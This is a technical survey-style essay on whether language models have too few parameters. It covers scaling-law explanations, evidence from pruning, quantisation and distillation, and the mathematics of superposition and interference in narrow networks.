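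For a minimal example, take one parameter θ and two skills, one of which needs θ to rise and the other to fall. If the first accounts for 90% of the data, the loss is

0.9(1 − θ)² + 0.1(1 + θ)²

This is lowest at θ = 0.8, where the common skill's level is 0.8 and the rare skill's is −0.8. Both started at zero, so training has made the rare skill worse.

Liu and colleagues saw this in simulations with 10 dimensions and between 5 and 100 skills in random directions. As they added skills, some were never learned, and some ended up worse than random guessing because they conflicted with more common ones. Others improved and then declined. Skills whose directions partly agreed helped each other.

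Liu and colleagues also simulated 1,000 skills in networks of different sizes, with the kth skill's frequency proportional to 1/k. The loss fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.34 up to about 250 dimensions, then dropped suddenly near 600. A drop was expected by 1,000 dimensions, where every skill can have its own perpendicular direction, and they suggest that overlapping directions may have made it happen earlier. If language also involves a finite number of skills, a large enough model might show a similar drop, but they don't expect one at current sizes.

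The agreement with Chinchilla's exponent is at most suggestive, because it depends on the choice of frequencies and on the assumption that skills are independent and have random directions. With the same frequencies, the quantization model would predict an exponent of zero.

### Finer resolution instead of more skills

A power law can also arise without a list of skills. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) treat the task as approximating a smooth function. Natural data fills only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and they model that part as a curved surface, or manifold, whose dimension d is the number of independent ways the data can vary.

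Suppose a network with N parameters divides this surface into about N patches and fits a flat piece to each one. The width of a patch is proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a flat approximation grows with the square of the width, and the squared error with its fourth power, so

reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

An exponent of 0.34 corresponds to about 12 dimensions. Halving the width of the patches then requires 2¹², or 4,096, times as many parameters and lowers the reducible loss by a factor of 16. A larger model becomes more precise everywhere rather than learning additional rare skills. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relationship in small networks trained to imitate other networks, where they could vary the number of dimensions. They also tested it on image classifiers and GPT-type language models.

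In both accounts, the loss falls with size because the smaller models are too small for the task. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this "resolution-limited" regime from a "variance-limited" one, in which a network is already wide enough and extra width only reduces random variation. The scaling exponent depends on the data in the first regime and is 1 in the second. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) applies this test to a family of chemistry models. It found an exponent of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data, and concluded that the networks were wide enough and that the main limit was the data. By the same test, language models look too small, since their exponent for model size is 0.34.

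An exponent of 1 can also occur when a network is much too narrow. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied small networks that represent many more features than they have dimensions. The loss from interference between the features was inversely proportional to the network's width for a wide range of feature frequencies.

*Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* extends the argument to whole language models, where one part of the loss falls as 1/width and another as 1/depth. The number of parameters, N, is roughly 12 × width² × depth, so if width and depth grow in proportion, the loss falls as N^(−1/3). This is also close to Chinchilla's exponent, but the derivation doesn't assume a long tail of skills or any particular dimension of the data. The exponent alone therefore can't show what larger models gain. The explanations may also be compatible, since *Neural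 Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* derives both the skill account and the manifold account from a single model of how data is structured.

### Tasks that a small network can hold

For some tasks, even a very small network is large enough. Liu and colleagues trained one to add two numbers modulo 59, which means adding them and taking the remainder after dividing by 59. The network had 100 neurons in each hidden layer and about 24,000 parameters, and they trained it on four-fifths of the 3,481 possible sums.

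A list of all the answers contains about 20,500 bits, since each answer is one of 59 numbers. At 2 bits per parameter, the network could store the whole list more than twice, and the general rule is much shorter than the list. The network was over-parameterised relative to its data and also large enough for its task. The training method caused the delay between memorising the training sums and solving new ones. The delay was long with the standard optimiser, Adam, but a simpler one called SignGD, which moves every parameter by the same amount at each step, almost eliminated it.

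Language includes many tasks like two-digit addition. A model may have more than enough parameters for that task but too few to learn everything else in its training text.

### Too few parameters or slow learning?

When larger models reach a lower loss, the smaller ones may have run out of capacity, or they may just have learned more slowly. The quantization model allows for both. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the number of skills learned after S steps grows as S^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as S^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.34, learning twice as many skills takes either twice as many parameters or 2.5 times as many steps. In both cases the missing skills are the rare ones, so a lack of rare knowledge doesn't show whether a model had too few parameters or too few training steps.

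Michaud and colleagues also point out that their model treats parameters only as storage, whereas larger networks in practice learn more from the same data. If every model in a comparison trains on the same number of tokens, some of the larger ones' advantage comes from faster learning.

The choice of optimiser also has an effect. Liu and colleagues repeated the odd-or-even task with several settings of Adam, training each network for 100,000 steps. Some settings gave a consistently lower exponent for network size than others. If storage were the only limit, the settings shouldn't have mattered. A network can also learn rare skills faster than one would expect from their frequency. When a network learned two such tasks, one ten times rarer than the other, the rarer one took only about twice as long, because the network made rapid progress on it after learning the common one.

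Chinchilla's formula is an attempt to separate the two causes by using one term for model size and another for the amount of training data. By that measure, GPT-3 probably fell short mostly because it hadn't finished learning, but that is a much less plausible explanation for Llama-3-8B's shortfall. Llama-3-8B's training text also seems to contain far more structure than the model could store.

Still, the size term is an extrapolation from models that trained for a limited time with one kind of optimiser. Yizhou Liu argues that loss falls slowly during training because of the way language models turn their outputs into probabilities, and that more steps on good, varied data would keep lowering the loss. A more direct test would be to train a small model on fresh text with several optimisers until its loss stopped falling, and compare that loss with a larger model's. If the small model reached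 about the same loss with every optimiser, and that loss was higher than the larger model's, a lack of parameters would be the most likely cause.

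## If models are too small, why can they be compressed?

Engineers can delete half of a large language model's parameters, or store each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, and often see almost no change in the model's test scores. They can also remove whole layers, or train a much smaller model to imitate the large one. We would expect a model that was too small for its task to need every parameter, so these results look like direct evidence of spare capacity.

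### Four ways to shrink a network

Pruning means deleting parameters, usually by setting them to zero. Some of the most extreme results come from small image classifiers. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained a network with 266,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, deleted about a fifth of the parameters (those closest to zero), and reset the rest to their random initial values. They then trained the smaller network and repeated the process. With 13.5% of its parameters left, the network was about 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the original. With 3.6% left, fewer than 10,000 parameters, it still matched the original's accuracy. Frankle and Carbin call these subnetworks "winning tickets" and hypothesise that every large, randomly initialised network contains one.

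Repeated retraining is too expensive for large language models. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, pruned them once and didn't retrain them. For each matrix W, they recorded its inputs X on some sample text and looked for a matrix Ŵ, with half its entries equal to zero, that minimises

‖WX − ŴX‖²

They applied this to OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion parameters. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 8.35 to 8.21. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss in nats, so lower is better.) The slight improvement seems to be specific to that test set. The choice of which parameters to delete matters a great deal. Deleting the half closest to zero raised the perplexity to about 43,000.

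Quantisation keeps the parameters but rounds them to fewer bits. When Frantar and Alistarh also rounded the half of OPT-175B's parameters left after pruning to 4 bits, the perplexity was 8.29, still below the original model's.

Entire layers can also be removed. If a block of layers hardly changes the direction of the residual stream, the layers after it receive nearly the same input without it. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the block that changed the direction least, then repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning. They could remove more than 40% of Llama-2-70B's 80 layers before its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, collapsed to the level of guessing. The limit was about 35% for Mistral-7B and 20% for the Qwen family. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that, among eight models, more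 layers could be removed from those with lower measured effective depth per layer, although the pattern weakened after adjusting for each model's total number of layers.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the one token that came next in the text. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. When a teacher already existed, distillation reached a given loss with less training than learning from ordinary text, up to an amount of training that rose with the student's size. Some students did better than their teachers.

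But with enough data or computation, ordinary training did at least as well as distillation. Distillation therefore seems to help a small model reach its limit sooner without raising the limit. Improving the teacher also helped only up to a point, after which it made the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this to a gap between what the two models can learn. So distillation is weaker evidence of spare room than it seems, because a student can match its teacher when the teacher hasn't learned as much as its size allows.

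### Fewer bits per parameter

Quantisation is the easiest of these results to reconcile with a model filled to capacity. If a trained transformer stores at most about 3.6 bits of information per parameter, most of each 16-bit parameter is unused, so rounding it to 8 bits need not remove anything the model has learned, as Allen-Zhu and Li showed with their biography models.

Rounding to 4 bits is a harder test, because a 4-bit weight barely has room for 3.6 bits of information, and rounding won't necessarily keep the most useful bits. The biography models lost most of their facts at 4 bits. A model that performs just as well after 4-bit rounding probably had some unused capacity.

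OPT-175B almost certainly had spare capacity. The compressed version keeps half the parameters at 4 bits each, plus one bit per original parameter to record which ones were kept. That averages 3 bits per original parameter, or 525 billion bits in total. The model's training text had only 180 billion tokens and, at 2.9 unpredictable bits per token, contains about 520 billion bits. Even after shrinking by a factor of five, the model would have had about enough room for its entire training text. Llama-3-8B's training text, by contrast, contains far more information than the model can store.

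Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, describe the exchange between bits and parameters with a formula. For a model trained with P-bit parameters, they replace the parameter count N in the Chinchilla formula with an effective count:

N_eff = N(1 − e^(−P/γ))

The fitted constant γ determines how quickly extra bits stop helping. N_eff is almost equal to N at high precision, but at low precision removing a bit is like removing parameters. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a similar correction for models with 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters. Kumar and colleagues estimate that training at 7 or 8 bits makes the best use of computation, and that going below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large to reach the same loss. Tolerance of 8-bit rounding is therefore evidence about the number format, and very weak evidence about whether the model has too many parameters.

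### Damage that average scores hide

Pruning may also do more harm than a single score shows. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested how well models recall facts from training separately from how well they use information in the prompt, two abilities that most tests mix together. They pruned OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters and measured how much they could remove before accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

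| Task | Share of parameters they could remove |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions, no supporting text | 30% |
| Web questions, no supporting text | 40% |
| Trivia questions, with supporting text | 50% |
| Search questions, with supporting text | 60% |
| Questions where the text contradicts the known fact | 70% |
| Learning a simple classification rule from examples | 60% |

As they were pruned, the models forgot facts well before they lost the ability to use information in a prompt. Smaller models trained separately showed the same pattern relative to larger ones, so the pattern isn't just a side effect of pruning. It also fits the idea that a long tail of facts takes up much of a model's capacity, because a model can use the same method to find an answer in any passage but has to store each fact separately.

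Still, these tests didn't sort facts by how often they appear in the training text, so they don't show that compression removes the rarest facts first. Researchers could easily test this with artificial data, where they control the frequencies.

Removing layers produced almost the opposite pattern. Llama-2-70B's MMLU score stayed flat until many layers were gone, but its scores on school mathematics problems and on a test of common-sense reasoning fell as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any. They suggest that early layers store much of the knowledge and that later ones do more of the reasoning. The test format could also matter, since MMLU offers four answers to choose from, and recognising the right one may be easier than producing it from memory. The missing layers were still useful despite the flat MMLU curve, since the loss on ordinary text rose steadily with every layer removed,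 even after the repair.

Benchmark accuracy can also level off while a pruned model is still recovering. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) removed 20% of the structure of two models and then retrained them. Average accuracy stopped improving after about 10 million tokens, but perplexity kept falling for up to 60 million.

Heavier pruning lowers even the average scores. *TraceNAS* (2026) reduced a Llama-2 model from 6.7 to 2.7 billion parameters and retrained it on 50 billion tokens. The smaller model averaged 63.1 over eight benchmarks, compared with 70.2 for the original. It lost 2.5 points on science questions but 15 on yes-or-no questions about a passage, so pruning doesn't always do the least harm to skills that involve the prompt.

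### Do heavily trained models compress less well?

If compression works by using up spare capacity, it should do more harm to models that have learned more per parameter. Results from the OPT family appear to fit this prediction. Removing half the parameters hardly affected the 175-billion-parameter model but raised the perplexity of the 125-million-parameter one from 27.66 to 36.85. Frantar and Alistarh speculate that larger models are easier to prune because they are over-parameterised. However, all the OPT models were trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest had about 1,440 tokens per parameter and the largest had about one. We therefore can't separate the effect of model size from that of training per parameter in this comparison.

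Kumar and colleagues varied the two separately. They trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then rounded the parameters after training. The extra loss from rounding to P bits followed

δ = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/c)

where C, a, b and c are fitted constants. Since a and b were similar, the damage depended mostly on D/N, the number of tokens per parameter. At very high ratios, more training made the rounded model worse, because the extra damage from rounding outweighed what the model had gained. Their explanation is that a model trained on more data packs more information into its parameters, so a small change to them destroys more. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from more than 1,500 quantised checkpoints (saved copies of models), although the training runs it used from the Pythia family covered only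 300 billion tokens.

In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) found that lowering the learning rate is another cause of this effect. Their finding weakens the evidence that long training uses up a model's spare capacity. They quantised hundreds of checkpoints from open models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. One of these models, SmolLM3, has 3 billion parameters, and its developers kept the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens. The damage from 4-bit rounding rose early in that period, stayed roughly level for the rest of it, and then rose sharply when the developers lowered the learning rate at the end of training.

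Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained a 160-million-parameter model on different amounts of data, from about 10 to 100 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate at the end of each run. Rounding did about the same damage in every case. When they used the earlier study's learning-rate schedule, they reproduced its result that more data made rounding more harmful. With their own schedule, the effect was weaker in a 70-million-parameter model and absent in the 160-million-parameter model.

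They trace the damage to the shape of the loss around the solution. When the learning rate falls, training settles in a narrower valley, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss more. Higher learning rates led to flatter solutions that tolerated rounding better, sometimes without raising the loss before rounding. Averaging several checkpoints had a similar benefit. Two models with the same size and nearly the same loss can therefore differ in how well they compress, so tolerance of rounding is a poor measure of how much of its capacity a model uses.

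How full a model is may still affect how well it compresses. Even in the shortest run with 160 million parameters, the training text contained about 50 times as much unpredictable information as the model could store. If the model was already close to its limit by the end of that run, ten times as much text would have made it only slightly fuller. To separate the effects of fullness and flatness, someone would need to vary how much information the model stores while keeping the flatness of the solution fixed.

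Pruning results on newer models are less impressive than the one for OPT-175B. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) tested several methods on the Qwen3 family, removing between 50% and 99% of the parameters. Most methods failed at the higher levels, and none worked on the smaller models at 99%. But almost any network should fail at 99%, so these failures don't show how well the models would tolerate ordinary levels of pruning.

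### Parameters that help only during training

Parameters that can be pruned without harm may still have been useful during training. Frankle and Carbin tested this by keeping the structure of their winning tickets but giving the parameters new random starting values. The networks learned more slowly and began to lose accuracy with about 21% of their parameters left, compared with 2.9% when they kept the original values. So a small network could hold a good solution, but training usually couldn't find it from a random start. Frankle and Carbin conjecture that large networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks, and so are more likely to include one whose starting values let it train well.

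Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, tested whether this advantage carries over to language models. They trained a model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, pruned it by half, and trained the result on 50 billion more. They compared it with networks of the same final structure that started from random values and trained on either 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. These are average accuracies on eight benchmarks:

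| What they removed | Pruned model | Random start, 50 billion tokens | Random start, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual parameters (Wanda) | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |
| Individual parameters (SparseGPT) | 67.5% | 61.9% | 66.3% |
| Parts of layers (FLAP) | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Parts of layers (Minitron) | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Whole layers (Minitron) | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

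With the same 50 billion tokens, the pruned model always outperformed the small network. When the small network got all 250 billion, it outperformed the models that had lost whole layers, but not those that had lost individual parameters. Xu and colleagues point to earlier findings that a network with a fixed, scattered pattern of zeros can get stuck in a poor solution when trained from scratch. Pruning a large model may avoid this because the positions of the zeros are chosen after the model has learned something.

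The remaining advantage is only about one percentage point, and Xu and colleagues ran each comparison with a single ordering of the data. The pruned model also took about 60% more computation by the usual count, because most of its training took place at full size. At the most extreme level of pruning, which left two of the 32 layers, starting from the large model gave almost no benefit even over training from scratch on 50 billion tokens.

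Pruning during training shows more exactly how much temporary parameters contribute. In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) started with models of 58 to 468 million parameters and removed 20 to 80% of the prunable ones during training. The best schedule began pruning after a quarter of the total computation and finished after three quarters. The final loss followed the Chinchilla formula when N, the parameter count, was averaged over the whole run, regardless of how many parameters were left at the end.

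Under that schedule, a model that ends with a fifth of its parameters has about two fifths of them on average over training. It should therefore reach the same loss as an ordinary model twice its final size. These runs used more than 200 tokens per prunable parameter, so the ordinary models were not undertrained by Chinchilla's standard. They could have represented a better solution than the one ordinary training found.

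### A model can be compressible and still too small

A model can be both compressible and too small for its task, since a smaller version may perform about as well while a larger model would perform better. For example, the ten-coefficient polynomial's best approximation to the degree-30 Chebyshev polynomial is a flat line at zero. We can therefore delete all ten coefficients without changing any prediction, even though the model is far too small to fit the curve.

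Language models are less extreme, but scaling laws also predict that large ones should lose little when they shrink. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, halving the number of parameters raises the size term by 27%. For a large model that term is already small, so the increase is tiny. We can compare this prediction with the damage that Frantar and Alistarh measured when they removed half the parameters of each OPT model:

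| Model | Tokens per parameter | Measured rise in loss (nats) | Predicted rise for a model half the size (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 1,440 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| OPT-1.3B | 138 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| OPT-2.7B | 67 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| OPT-13B | 14 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| OPT-30B | 6 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| OPT-175B | 1 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The match is rough, as we should expect, because the formula describes models trained at the smaller size and on different text. But the formula does predict that halving the largest model would make almost no difference, even though it also predicts that every model in the table would improve with more parameters. For Llama-3-8B, it predicts that halving the size would raise the loss by about 0.05 nats and doubling it would lower the loss by about 0.04. A change of 0.05 nats could easily go unnoticed on a benchmark.

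Compressibility weakens one part of the case that models are too small. The size term in a scaling law describes the parameter settings that ordinary training finds, which may not be the best ones. Experiments that prune during training show that better settings exist at the same size, so the size term overstates the shortage of parameters. These experiments suggest that a good training method can make a model perform like one about twice as large. For Llama-3-8B, that would reduce the size term from 0.17 to about 0.14 nats, so most of it would remain.

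## What happens inside a network that has too few dimensions?

A network with more features to represent than dimensions can either drop some features or keep more of them by storing them in overlapping directions. Researchers call the second option superposition. It causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

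The number of dimensions here is the width of a layer, meaning the number of activations it has. This is far smaller than the number of parameters. A model with billions of parameters may pass only a few thousand numbers from layer to layer for each token.

### A toy model of superposition

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, invented their own. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is usually zero, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

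h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction for feature i, and a column length near zero means that the network has dropped the feature. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction. A negative bias b lowers each of these values a little, and the ReLU function then replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes weak interference. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, with more weight on the features the researchers chose to make important.

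Without the ReLU, superposition never helps, and the network does best by giving the m most important features perpendicular directions and dropping the rest. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on how often the features are active. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network kept only five. As the features became rarer, it kept more of them. At first it put less important features in opposite pairs, two to a dimension. Then it used other arrangements, and the more important features began to share dimensions too. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, formed the corners of a regular pentagon.

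To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. Each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, and each corner of a pentagon has 2/5. These fractions can't add up to more than m, so they work like a budget. In networks with 400 identical features and 30 dimensions, the features clustered at particular fractions, such as 1/2, 2/3 (triangles) and 3/4 (tetrahedra). Elhage and colleagues think that the neat shapes may be partly a quirk of the toy model, but they expect superposition itself to occur in real networks.

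### Two features in one dimension

In their survey, Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which a network has a single number, h, to store two independent features. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

It could store the first feature and always read the second as 0. The squared error is then 1 whenever the second feature is active, or p on average. Alternatively, it could store the features as opposites, with h = f₁ − f₂, and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h):

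| Active features | h | Readings | Squared error | Probability at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.9025 |
| first only | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| second only | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| both | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 | 0.0025 |

Mistakes occur only when both features are active, so the average error is 2p². At p = 0.05, dropping a feature gives an average error of 0.05, while storing both gives 0.005. At p = 0.001, the error from storing both is 500 times smaller than the error from dropping one.

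The comparison slightly overstates the error from dropping a feature, because the network could output the feature's average value, p, instead of 0. That lowers the error to p(1 − p), or 0.0475 in the example. Storing both features is then better when p is below 1/3, rather than 1/2.

The ReLU is essential because the best linear estimate from h recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. The errors on the two features add up to p(1 − p), which equals the error from dropping one feature and guessing its average.

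Many features of language occur far less than 5% of the time. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, each of whom probably comes up less than once in a million tokens. Two such people will almost never come up together by chance, so the model can store them in overlapping directions with little interference.

Features that do occur together are harder to store this way. If three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, the ReLU recovers any one of them perfectly when it is active alone. But when all three are equally active, their directions cancel out and h is zero, the same as when none are active, so no readout can distinguish the two inputs. In the toy models, training tended to avoid this by assigning perpendicular directions to features that often occur together, as long as there were enough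 dimensions.

### How much must the directions overlap?

A space with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. The Welch bound gives the least overlap that is possible. For n directions of length 1,

largest overlap ≥ √[(n − m) / (m(n − 1))]

where the overlap of two directions is the absolute value of their dot product.

The bound follows from the n-by-n table of all the dot products, WᵀW. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, but at most m of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when m eigenvalues equal n/m each, so it is at least n²/m. Subtracting the n diagonal entries and dividing by the n(n − 1) others gives an average squared overlap of at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), and the largest squared overlap can't be below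 the average.

For 50,000 directions, about one for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, the largest overlap must be at least 0.031 in 1,024 dimensions and 0.015 in 4,096. When the number of directions n is much larger than the number of dimensions m, the bound is close to 1/√m, so quadrupling m halves it. Adding more directions then hardly changes the bound, which is still 0.031 for a million directions in 1,024 dimensions. But the largest overlap can only equal the bound if all the overlaps are equal, which is impossible for more than m(m + 1)/2 directions, or about 525,000 in 1,024 dimensions. Beyond that number, some pairs must overlap by more than the bound.

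An overlap of 0.031 is small, but interference from many active features accumulates. If 100 features are active at full strength and their overlaps with some inactive feature have random signs, that feature's reading will typically be off by about √100 × 0.031, or 0.31. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical error is 0.15. A more negative bias would remove more of this false signal but would also weaken true signals.

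Interference also makes a network more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, because an attacker can shift the reading of one feature by slightly changing many others. In the toy models, this vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed.

### Dropped features and crowded features

A shortage of dimensions can therefore raise the loss because some features are missing or because features interfere with each other. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu and colleagues trained networks that had mainly one problem or the other, and found that loss depends on width differently in the two cases.

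Liu and colleagues used nearly the same toy model, but gave the features different frequencies, with an average of one active at a time. They controlled superposition by changing the weight decay. With a weight decay of 0.1, the directions of rare features shrank to almost nothing, and the network kept roughly as many features as it had dimensions, which they call weak superposition. With a weight decay of −1, each training step pushed the length of every direction towards 1, so the network kept all the features and their directions had to overlap, which they call strong superposition.

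Under weak superposition, nearly all the loss comes from the dropped features. An active feature takes a value between 0 and 2, with an average square of 4/3, so

loss ≈ (4/3) × (p_{k+1} + p_{k+2} + … + pₙ)

where pᵢ is the frequency of the ith commonest feature and k is the number that the network keeps. If the frequencies fall as i^−α, with α above 1, and k is close to the width m, the loss falls roughly as m^−(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers it by only 13%. This is the same calculation as in the quantization model, with features in place of skills. If the frequencies don't follow a power law, neither does the loss.

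Under strong superposition, the network keeps every feature, and the loss comes from interference. When feature j is active, it shifts the reading of another feature i by an amount proportional to wᵢ · wⱼ, so the squared error is proportional to (wᵢ · wⱼ)². By the Welch calculation, the average squared overlap is about 1/m when there are many more features than the m dimensions, so doubling the width halves the loss.

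Liu and colleagues tested this with 10,240 features and widths (m) from 8 to 1,024. They fitted the loss as a power of 1/m for three patterns of feature frequency. The exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05 when frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly. At the same width, networks with strong superposition had lower losses than those with weak superposition.

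The exponent does change if a few features are much more common than the rest. Only about m²/2 directions can stay nearly perpendicular, and training reserves those for the common features, while the rare ones crowd together. When the crowded features dominate the loss, it falls as m^−2(α−1). Liu and colleagues summarise their results with the rule

exponent ≈ max{1, 2(α − 1)}

so the exponent stays near 1 until α exceeds about 1.5. They found this rule by experiment and can explain its two extremes, but they haven't derived the point at which one gives way to the other.

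Width alone can also move a network from dropping features to crowding them. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, made all 10,000 features equally common and equally important, with about 50 active at a time. Narrow networks still didn't treat them equally. They represented some features strongly and dropped the others almost completely, even though nothing distinguished the two groups. Wider networks kept more features, until at a critical width they kept them all. This critical width grows roughly as

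m* ∼ E ln(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features. For these networks the formula gives about 265, up to a constant factor.

The change happens because dropping a feature adds the same amount to the loss at any width m, while keeping it causes interference that falls as 1/m. Below the critical width, most of the loss comes from missing features, so extra dimensions lower it only slowly, while above that width the loss falls as 1/m. If some features are more common than others, the network adds the rare ones last, and the critical width is larger.

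It is hard to tell whether language models exceed the critical width, because nobody knows how many features they need. If there were 100 million features, with 100 active for any one token, the formula would give a critical width of about 1,400, which many models exceed. But both feature counts are guesses, and the formula assumes that features are independent and add up linearly. Guo and colleagues also cite a distillation experiment in which the loss of very narrow students of a language model stopped falling at a minimum level, as would happen if they had dropped some of the features.

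### Do language models follow the same law?

Liu and colleagues tested their prediction on four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature. A language model's last matrix has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so researchers can measure the overlaps between these directions directly. Token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, for which the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/m.

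The average squared overlap between token directions did fall roughly as 1/m. They then measured each model's loss on four collections of text and fitted

loss = C/m^a + constant

with a constant that depended on the model family and the text. The fitted exponent, a, was 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from the published scaling law and the way those models' widths grow with their parameter counts.

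The overlaps are weaker evidence than they look. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/m, so this result doesn't require training to have arranged the tokens in any special way. Superposition in the last matrix is also unsurprising, since the matrix has tens of thousands of token directions and at most a few thousand dimensions. The fitted exponent is more informative, because the loss could have fallen at a different rate. But the wider models in each family usually also have more layers, so the fit can't separate the effect of width from that of depth.

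Shi and colleagues argue that the measurements support one interpretation of the last matrix, but that a matching exponent doesn't show what makes the loss fall in the network as a whole. They recommend testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers vary the width or the statistics of the features. The toy model only has to reproduce its input, whereas a language model has to predict the next token.

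Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, try to separate width from depth with the formula

loss = c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

where D is the number of training tokens, m is the width, ℓ is the number of layers and the rest are fitted constants. They interpret the width term as interference, and the depth term as errors that partly average out across layers. If the formula is right, a model with the best shape and the best balance of size and data owes its reducible loss to limited training, width and depth in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. Interference would then cause a third of it.

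The evidence for the width term is weaker than for the training term. Liu and Gore acknowledge that the Pythia models cover too small a range of sizes to support firm conclusions about width and depth. The Chinchilla data fit the formula better, but the researchers fixed the exponents in advance and left out runs with too little training. They report that the formula also fits well with free exponents. They acknowledge that most theorists favour explanations like the quantization model, in which the exponents depend on the data.

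### Computing takes more room than storing

A network also has to combine its stored features into new ones, for example to detect that a text is about rivers and contains the word "bank". Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing new features this way can require far more dimensions than storing features does.

If only a few features are active at once, the width needed to store m′ features grows only as log m′. To compute m′ features, a network needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters, so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Going from a million features to a trillion would therefore double the width needed for storage but multiply the number of neurons needed for computation by about 1,400.

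The proof uses a counting argument, like the one that limits memorisation. Suppose a network has to output its input features in a different order, and its parameters determine which order. A million features have 1,000,000! possible orders, so the parameters must hold at least log₂(1,000,000!) bits, or about 18.5 million. At 2 bits per parameter, that takes about 9.2 million parameters, the number in a square matrix with about 3,000 rows. A much narrower layer might be able to represent the active features, but it would have too few parameters to specify the new order.

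Adler and Shavit prove a similar limit for networks that compute whether particular pairs of features are both active, and show that the limit remains even if the network is allowed some errors. They also construct a network that computes these pairs with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons, so the lower limit can't be raised much.

They present the result as a limit on how far compression can go. Shi and colleagues point out that it applies to a single design that must be able to compute any function in a large family when given the right parameters. One particular function may need much less information. Leaving a million features in their original order, for instance, requires none. The limit therefore matters for language models to the extent that language involves many arbitrary associations, and it doesn't show how small any particular model could be.

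Training can discover some of this shared computation. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious solution uses two neurons per feature and covers only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, the network shared neurons between them and handled more than 40. In one trained network, a neuron served two features, which produced a false signal for one of them. Another neuron pushed that signal below zero, and the final ReLU removed it. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may also be noisy simulations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron.

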